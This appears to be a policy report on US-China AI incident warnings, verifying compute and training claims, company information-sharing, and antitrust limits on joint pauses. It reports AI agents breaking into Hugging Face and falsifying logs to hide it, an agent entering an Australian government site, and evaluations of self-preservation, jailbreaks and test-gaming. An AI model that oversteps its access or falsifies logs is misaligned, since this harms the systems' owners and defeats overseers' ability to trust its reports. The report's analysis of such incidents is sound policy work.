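It isn't clear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks that both governments had promised for November. Published accounts of Shenzhen mostly describe the presidents' meeting, and KJZZ found that the trip produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi aimed to drag things out. Continued talks are still an improvement, because the two countries held no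 official talks on AI for more than two years after Geneva. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Following one incident through the channel

The intrusion of OpenAI's agents into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that much of the incident channel is still missing. The Indian Express described two agents, while VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

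The US and China had not yet agreed on a channel, so the Chinese government could learn of the intrusion from OpenAI's public disclosure. If the same thing happened now, a warning would have to pass through five steps.

| Step | Who would act | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the intrusion | OpenAI or Hugging Face | Yes, though nothing guarantees that they notice quickly |
| Report it to the US government | OpenAI | Only in part |
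| Decide whether it is serious enough to pass on | An American government office | No agreed threshold |
| Alert Beijing | The same office | Agreed in principle, but nobody has said who would staff it |
| Respond to the alert | Chinese officials and companies | No agreed procedure |

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could share reports of serious AI incidents, both governments would have to make their main AI companies report them. China may be closer to this, since RAND found some form of incident reporting in all three of China's AI regulations.

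Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. The reports go to the state's emergency office, not to the US federal government. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which this intrusion did not. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, so the falsified logs might qualify. But that clause requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

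Once the report reached Washington, the decision to alert Beijing would depend on the threshold for alerts. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission, which would have required the US to send an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The US probably wouldn't have had to send an alert under that threshold.

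A low threshold would produce many alerts. Anthropic alone found three break-ins in its old test runs, and officials might stop reading alerts carefully if every such incident triggered one. A high threshold would leave out the near misses that developers can learn most from. Countries could address both problems by sending minor incidents to technical staff and only the worst to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that leaders on both sides should hear quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems. By that standard, the Hugging Face case would have gone only to technical staff.

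The Chinese government would have had good reason to want an early warning. Chinese companies publish their models on Hugging Face and would want to know whether the intruders had altered any files. They would also want enough detail to check their own test environments. Chinese officials would have to pass the alert on to the companies, and the US would have to be willing to describe the weakness. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

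The channel would be most valuable if an American agent broke into a Chinese system. Chinese investigators would trace the intruder to an American company's computers and see that it had tried to cover its tracks, which would look very much like espionage. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent this, but only if Beijing believed it, and Beijing would know that a government whose spies had been caught could also blame a runaway agent.

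A Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, suggests that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Officials could rehearse a case like the one involving Hugging Face to learn which office should answer, what it would need to know and how long a message would take, without revealing anything about a real model.

Even if the channel between Washington and Beijing worked perfectly, it would leave out other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for health statistics, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The agreement between Washington and Beijing would give Australia no right to a warning in such a case. Australia signed the September statement asking governments to share incident reports, but the US did not.

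## Can commitments be checked without exposing secrets?

The US and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither could tell whether the other's warnings were true or complete. Larger promises, such as a limit on training runs, would need verification. Inspectors might have to enter data centres and examine training records and models, which contain many of the most valuable secrets of companies and governments.

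### When no inspection suits both sides

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the same problem for weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage.

A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose country B has promised not to carry out secret training runs. Getting away with one would be worth 4 to B, and getting caught would be worth −6. If p is the chance of getting caught, the expected value of cheating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, so B will keep its promise only if p is at least 40%.

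Suppose Country A's satellites and spies would catch Country B breaking the agreement only 10% of the time. Inspections raise the chance, but they also show A some of B's weaknesses. The agreement is worth 3 to A, so A will abandon it if exploiting those weaknesses would be worth more than 3. Suppose also that each extra 10 percentage points of detection gives A information worth 0.5 at a site with few other secrets and 1.5 at a site with many.

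| Chance of catching B | Does B keep its promise? | Value of what A learns, few secrets | Value of what A learns, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | No | 1 | 3 |
| 40% | Yes | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | Yes | 3 | 9 |
| 80% | Yes | 3.5 | 10.5 |

At the site with few secrets, any detection rate from 40% to 70% satisfies both countries. At the site with many secrets, A would abandon the agreement if the rate rose above 30%, and B would cheat if it were below 40%, so no level of inspection works, even though both countries would prefer an agreement to none. They could still agree if A's satellites became good enough to catch 40% of cheating on their own, or if B moved its other secrets elsewhere.

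Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the US would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. They failed partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its forces were.

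Domestic politics also affects how much checking a government demands. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise keep suggesting new ways a country might cheat and demand that inspectors rule out every one.

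Daley places AI data centres between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and biological laboratories, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies.

### Four claims and how to check them

The severity of the conflict depends on what a state or company claims. The four claims below would all be useful to a rival, but some are much easier to check than others.

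| Claim | How to check it | What the check could reveal | How mature the method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| We have this many advanced chips | Track production, inspect sites, use satellites | Where a country's computing power is | Good for new chips and large sites, poor for small ones |
| Our training run was this large | Compare logs with power use, repeat parts of the run | Training methods, pace of research, military work | Early research |
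| This model passed this test | Repeat the test on the same model | The model's abilities, the test's questions | Easy for open-weight models, experimental for closed ones |
| We reported every serious incident | Search logs, interview staff, ask victims | Security holes, customers' data | Mostly missing |

#### The number of chips

A country would declare how many advanced AI chips it has, what type they are, who owns them and where they are. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to the data centre (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

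Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can find a site of that size. Researchers measure computing power in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip, and 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. They need large cooling towers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one trial, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.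 These results assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice.

A complete register of chips would also be a list of targets for sabotage. To reduce this risk, a country could hand over the register in encrypted form and unlock only the entries that inspectors selected for a visit.

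#### The size of a training run

A company would announce a training run in advance and state how many operations it would use, where and when. Inspectors could estimate the actual number of operations from the data centre's logs, which record how many chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used. They could check whether the logs are plausible using meters on the data centre's power supply and network. But if the chips were busy for 100 days and the declared run took 60, the company would have to explain the other 40, which may have been spent on a customer's confidential work.

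Inspectors could also repeat parts of the run. During training, the company would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and immediately give inspectors a fingerprint of each copy. A fingerprint is a number computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the contents. Later, the inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights, and check whether they arrived at the next copy. If the company had faked 10% of the intervals, repeating 20 would expose the faking 88% of the time.

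To repeat a training step, inspectors need the company's data, code and weights. To keep these secret, inspectors would have to work on sealed computers that release only the result, and both sides would have to trust those computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the similar problem of how to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust. Bucknall and colleagues say the hardware for checking compute is at an early stage and warn that it would have to resist physical tampering.

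Even a series of bare confirmations could show a rival how often a company starts a new experiment. Combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, the confirmations might also show when the next model is due. A rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that, in arms control generally, technology that improves monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach if it also improves espionage.

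Daley proposes "filterability", which means that inspectors should collect only what they need to confirm the claim, and the inspected side should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The Joint Verification Experiment did something similar by blocking signals, and the Open Skies Treaty by limiting cameras. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a hostile government.

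Separating a conclusion from the secrets behind it is difficult even when the inspector isn't a rival. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers.

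#### A test result

Under an agreement to verify test results, a company would name the model, the test, the settings and the score. If the model is open-weight, anyone with enough chips can repeat the test. American testers can therefore check many claims about Chinese models without asking permission, but Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. The agreement would thus require much more new disclosure from American companies than from Chinese ones.

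Testing a closed model requires an arrangement in which the testers can't copy the weights and the company can't read the test questions. A fingerprint of the weights would tie the result to one model, so the company couldn't submit a harmless version for testing and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop such "verifiable audits" together. They consider methods for mathematically proving a model's behaviour far too undeveloped for language models.

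Testing also takes money. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Even an accurate result can mislead if the model recognised the test.

#### A complete list of incidents

Inspectors can check a reported incident by reading the logs and talking to the victim. Showing that a company has left nothing out is much harder. When Anthropic reviewed its old tests, it found three break-ins among more than 141,000 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one break-in, and would have had to read about 29,000 for a 50% chance.

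AI could search all of a company's logs, but they may contain customers' data and descriptions of security holes. Inspectors could instead compare the company's list of incidents with lists from other sources, such as victims. If victims independently reported 20 serious incidents and the company's list included 15 of them, the company was probably reporting about three-quarters of its serious incidents. This works only when victims notice what happened, and it misses accidents that stay inside the company. For those, inspectors would depend on employees willing to talk.

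Inspectors do not yet have a list to check, and the remaining gaps are mostly legal. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Leading companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its commitments are voluntary and do not include notifying regulators. The Chinese government has broad power over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident mechanism was not yet operational and that warnings still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

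### A design for monitoring almost every chip

The most detailed monitoring plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

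Intelligence agencies and police would first look for existing chips, using sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites and would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later take over some of this work. The US and China would each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on the other or on an international agency.

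The limit of 16 H100s makes sense for training. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But 1,000 hidden chips would need only a month, and satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 or more. So the coalition would depend heavily on informants and on keeping track of chips before they disappeared.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because better methods would undermine the limits. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose interviews and whistleblower protections. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), explores how to check such bans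 but warns that its findings could help people evade them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the US would give up its lead. A government would accept both only if it feared superintelligence more than it feared its rival. In the earlier example, if the agreement were worth 6 to country A instead of 3, A would keep to it at detection rates of up to 50%, even at the site with many secrets. Inspections could then be thorough enough to stop B from cheating. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their plan doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

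### Why compute is a weakening measure

Most proposals for inspecting AI rely on measuring compute, because training a frontier model takes many expensive chips and a lot of power, which inspectors can detect before the model exists. But compute is only an indirect measure of how capable the model will be, which is what governments want to know.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability at the same level, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²² after four years. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, few enough to fit in a building that looks no different from a hotel in satellite images. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design alone saved about two years' worth of compute. Finke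 (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a fixed limit on compute therefore wouldn't pause AI development, even if it were below what companies commonly use.

Anthropic has provided evidence of how little compute a frontier model now needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of these models. Forethought's proposed limit for members of a joint project is ten times higher.

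Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits based on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Unlike compute, loss takes better methods into account. But it ignores the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on a general index of capability:

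| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It might also have encouraged companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

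Loss is also harder for an outsider to check. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss depends on the text a company uses to measure it and on how its models divide text into pieces. Two rivals would need to agree on both, and inspectors would need access to the version of the model that existed before later training.

The same difficulty affects "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations to account for better methods. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers it a better guide to capability than pretraining compute alone. But to calculate it, an inspector has to know how efficient a company's methods are. Companies guard that information closely, and power meters can't measure it. A measure that reflects capability more accurately is likely to require an inspector to know more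 secrets.

However, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it to try out ideas as well as to train the models they release. This suggests that a country's total stock of chips will remain informative for longer than the size of its largest training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee AI agents. A rival would learn a lot from those figures, but they would also give earlier warning of rapid progress than a limit that most new models never reach.

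### Building the checks together

If an American company built the device that counted operations in Chinese data centres, China would suspect it was also a spying tool. If a Chinese company built it, the US would suspect a backdoor that let China fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals are more likely to trust and use a device they have developed together. Joint development would also help the device work with both countries' chips, which matters more as export controls push China towards its own designs.

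Publishing the design and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make a backdoor harder to hide, much as people came to trust the AES encryption standard through open scrutiny. But an open design doesn't prove that a particular device matches it, because a factory could add a hidden component. The two countries could make a large batch, let each side take apart a random sample, and install the rest under seal. Some designs would avoid part of the problem by measuring power or network traffic from outside the chips, so neither country would have to reveal how its chips work.

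Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study this question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what the two countries could verify and the limits of verification. They argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks.

Scientists can also test verification tools before governments negotiate a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later built into the treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he recommends short rounds of testing that might begin as parallel exercises in each country. American and Chinese engineers could each try the same device on their own computers, then compare how much cheating it caught and how much other information it revealed.

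## Why would companies open their work to rivals and outsiders?

No treaty requires AI companies to accept inspectors, so most of what outsiders know about frontier models is what the companies choose to tell them. Some disclosures are worth making even though the company usually bears the drawbacks alone while its rivals and the public share the benefit.

### What a company gains and what it risks

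AI companies partly share a reputation. If one company's agents shut down a hospital, customers and politicians will probably become warier of the whole industry. Suppose a serious accident at any one of six companies would cost each of them $1 billion. If a warning from one company cuts the yearly risk of such an accident at each of its five rivals by one percentage point, the sender saves an expected $50 million a year, so it gains if sending the warning costs less than that. Describing a way around safeguards costs almost nothing. But sharing a training method might win rivals far more than $50 million in sales, so the company would keep it secret.

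Openness can also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

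A company that already discloses a lot has another reason to want a law requiring disclosure, because complying would cost its rivals more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that reported spending on federal lobbying in the US reached $5.3 billion in 2025, and argues that companies spend that much to get rules that suit them rather than fewer rules. Companies may also offer some disclosure in exchange for lighter regulation elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for national rules on frontier AI explained how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure dangerous capabilities.

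Companies also have good reasons to hold back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry's main safety group, lists fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. For example, if a company shares an honest account of an accident, the victims' lawyers can learn from it what the company knew and when.

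| Disclosure | Main gain | Main risk | Would a company tell its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way round safeguards | Rivals fix the same flaw and send warnings back | A leak helps attackers | Yes, in confidence |
| Signs of a particular attacker | Rivals can block the attacker too | Customers' privacy | Yes, in confidence |
| Tests of a released model | Trust | Bad publicity | Yes |
| A full account of an accident | Others avoid repeating it | Lawsuits, exposed security holes | In part |
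| A new training method | Safer models elsewhere | Lost lead | Rarely |
| Date and size of the next training run | Rivals may feel less need to hurry | Lost lead, antitrust trouble | No, but perhaps a regulator |
| Weights of a closed model | Outsiders can study it freely | Anyone can copy the product | No |

The disclosures worth making for a company mostly describe dangers that several companies' models share. They include little about the company's next product, which a government worried about a race would most want to know about.

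### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

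Suppose Microsoft finds a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards) that works on several companies' models. It can send the prompt to the other members in confidence. They may use it to train their models to refuse such requests, to improve their tests or to catch people who try the same trick, but not to improve their products in other ways. This restriction makes sharing safer for Microsoft, though it would be hard to prove that a rival had broken it.

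After almost a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols. They had also developed guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could come from either a student or an attacker. The Forum says this led to real improvements in safety, but it gave no figures for how much each member shared, so outsiders can't tell whether a company shared generously or only read what others sent.

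The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. It argues that if telling a rival about a near miss triggered a duty to tell a regulator, companies would tell their rivals less. This is probably true, but the separation also suits the companies, because regulators would hear only about the worst accidents. A law could reduce the conflict by requiring reports of serious incidents and promising not to punish companies for what they voluntarily share about smaller ones.

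Musk's company xAI doesn't belong to the Forum, and neither does any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with nonmember companies, starting with other frontier developers.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

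In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations. They looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with harmful projects, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's team tested whether Anthropic's models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or deceived people.

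All the models had problems, though none behaved disastrously. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models did.

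A company that publishes a rival's good results is easier to believe when it publishes bad ones. The exercise also gave each company tests that its own staff hadn't designed. Both gave up little in return, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to explain how it had trained them. But the results came too late to affect the release of those models, and by the time OpenAI (2025) published its findings, it had already launched GPT-5. Testing each other's unreleased models would be more useful, but it would show each company what the other planned to release and roughly when.

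### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details in separate agreements, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that OpenAI's charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or explain how to estimate its chance of success. OpenAI would have to decide that AGI was near and that a responsible rival was ahead. Admitting this would be very expensive for a company whose investors expect it to win. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are now about equally capable, which makes it even easier to argue that nobody is close to building AGI before OpenAI.

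Keeping the promise might also be illegal. A company can stop competing on its own, but it can't assist a rival without the rival's agreement. Felstead thinks a deal in which OpenAI withdrew its products and helped a competitor might count as an unlawful agreement to limit output.

### When joint safety work looks like collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

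| Joint work | What it could count as | How a court would probably judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models or exchanging incident reports | Joint research | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Safety exchanges that reveal prices or release dates | Sharing competitively sensitive information | Depends on whether it weakens competition |
| A minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Price fixing | Illegal per se |
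| One company serving businesses and another serving consumers, to avoid duplication | Dividing a market | Illegal per se |
| An agreement to pause development | Limiting output | At serious risk of being illegal per se |

Most safety work is therefore probably lawful. But Felstead argues that companies can't be sure, and that even a lawsuit they eventually win could take years. Customers and state governments can also sue, even if federal officials approve of what a company is doing.

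A joint pause carries the greatest legal risk. Suppose a new Google model fails a test for helping with biological weapons, and the other leading companies also stop work on similar models until somebody finds a fix. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have described four ways of arranging this, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little risk because the companies haven't agreed on anything.
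- The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court could condemn this without considering their reasons.
- Each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another from selling its product.
- A law requires them to pause. Obeying it would not break antitrust law.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Felstead (2026) observes that what would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Good intentions might not be a legal defense. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that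 a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

Felstead proposes several remedies, including that Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already protects some joint research. Suppose a joint testing project breaks antitrust law and costs customers $100 million. Normally the companies would owe three times that amount. If they had notified the government of the project under the Act, they could limit the damages to $100 million, and the court would have to apply the rule of reason. The Act doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

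Congress could also copy a 2015 law that let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. It would make the Forum's members more comfortable sharing warnings, but an exemption for exchanging information and assistance wouldn't clearly cover a pause.

Other remedies don't need Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed that a group with no more than 20% of a market was safe from antitrust challenge. That wouldn't help the leading AI companies, so new guidelines would need a separate rule for safety work. Companies can also describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask how it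 would respond. These steps are quicker than a new law, but they don't stop customers from suing, and the next administration can reverse them. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents had asked for protection for safety work.

Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because a few of them already dominate the market. That limit is sensible, since companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily start discussing what to charge for them. An American exemption also wouldn't bind foreign regulators, so a pause that included European or Chinese companies might need approval in several jurisdictions.

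### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Amodei (2026) proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two are coordination between companies and coordination with China. The third is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else.

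Under the terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

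An evaluator inside the company could see things that tests of a finished model miss, such as a training process that rewards cheating. It could also tell rivals whether Anthropic was keeping its promises without revealing its methods. This would build trust with less disclosure than opening the company to competitors. But Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made a similar commitment, is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have intellectual property to protect. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research in October, it could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

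Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president and now works at Anthropic. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a reason not to upset it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors must follow common standards and can lose their licences.

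Il Foglio sees the plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic wants governments to impose the same evaluators on its competitors. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. But a company that was sincerely worried would also want its rivals to follow the same rules, since it can't make the industry safe alone. A better test of its motives is how much it gives up before its rivals have to give up anything.

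Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices in this and other decisions, but also discusses a critic's list of retreats. For example, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show its models were safe enough.

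On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. He wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic is willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to as well.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. The delay is probably real, though, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its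 IPO prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock.

The next day Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for limits on how powerful superintelligent AI can become, while Anthropic wanted the pace of development to match progress on safety. Making every company stop at the same level would let slower companies catch up with the leader, whereas making them all wait the same number of days after each model would keep the leader ahead. The two companies may therefore find it harder to agree on a specific rule than on the need for one.

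### The White House Accord

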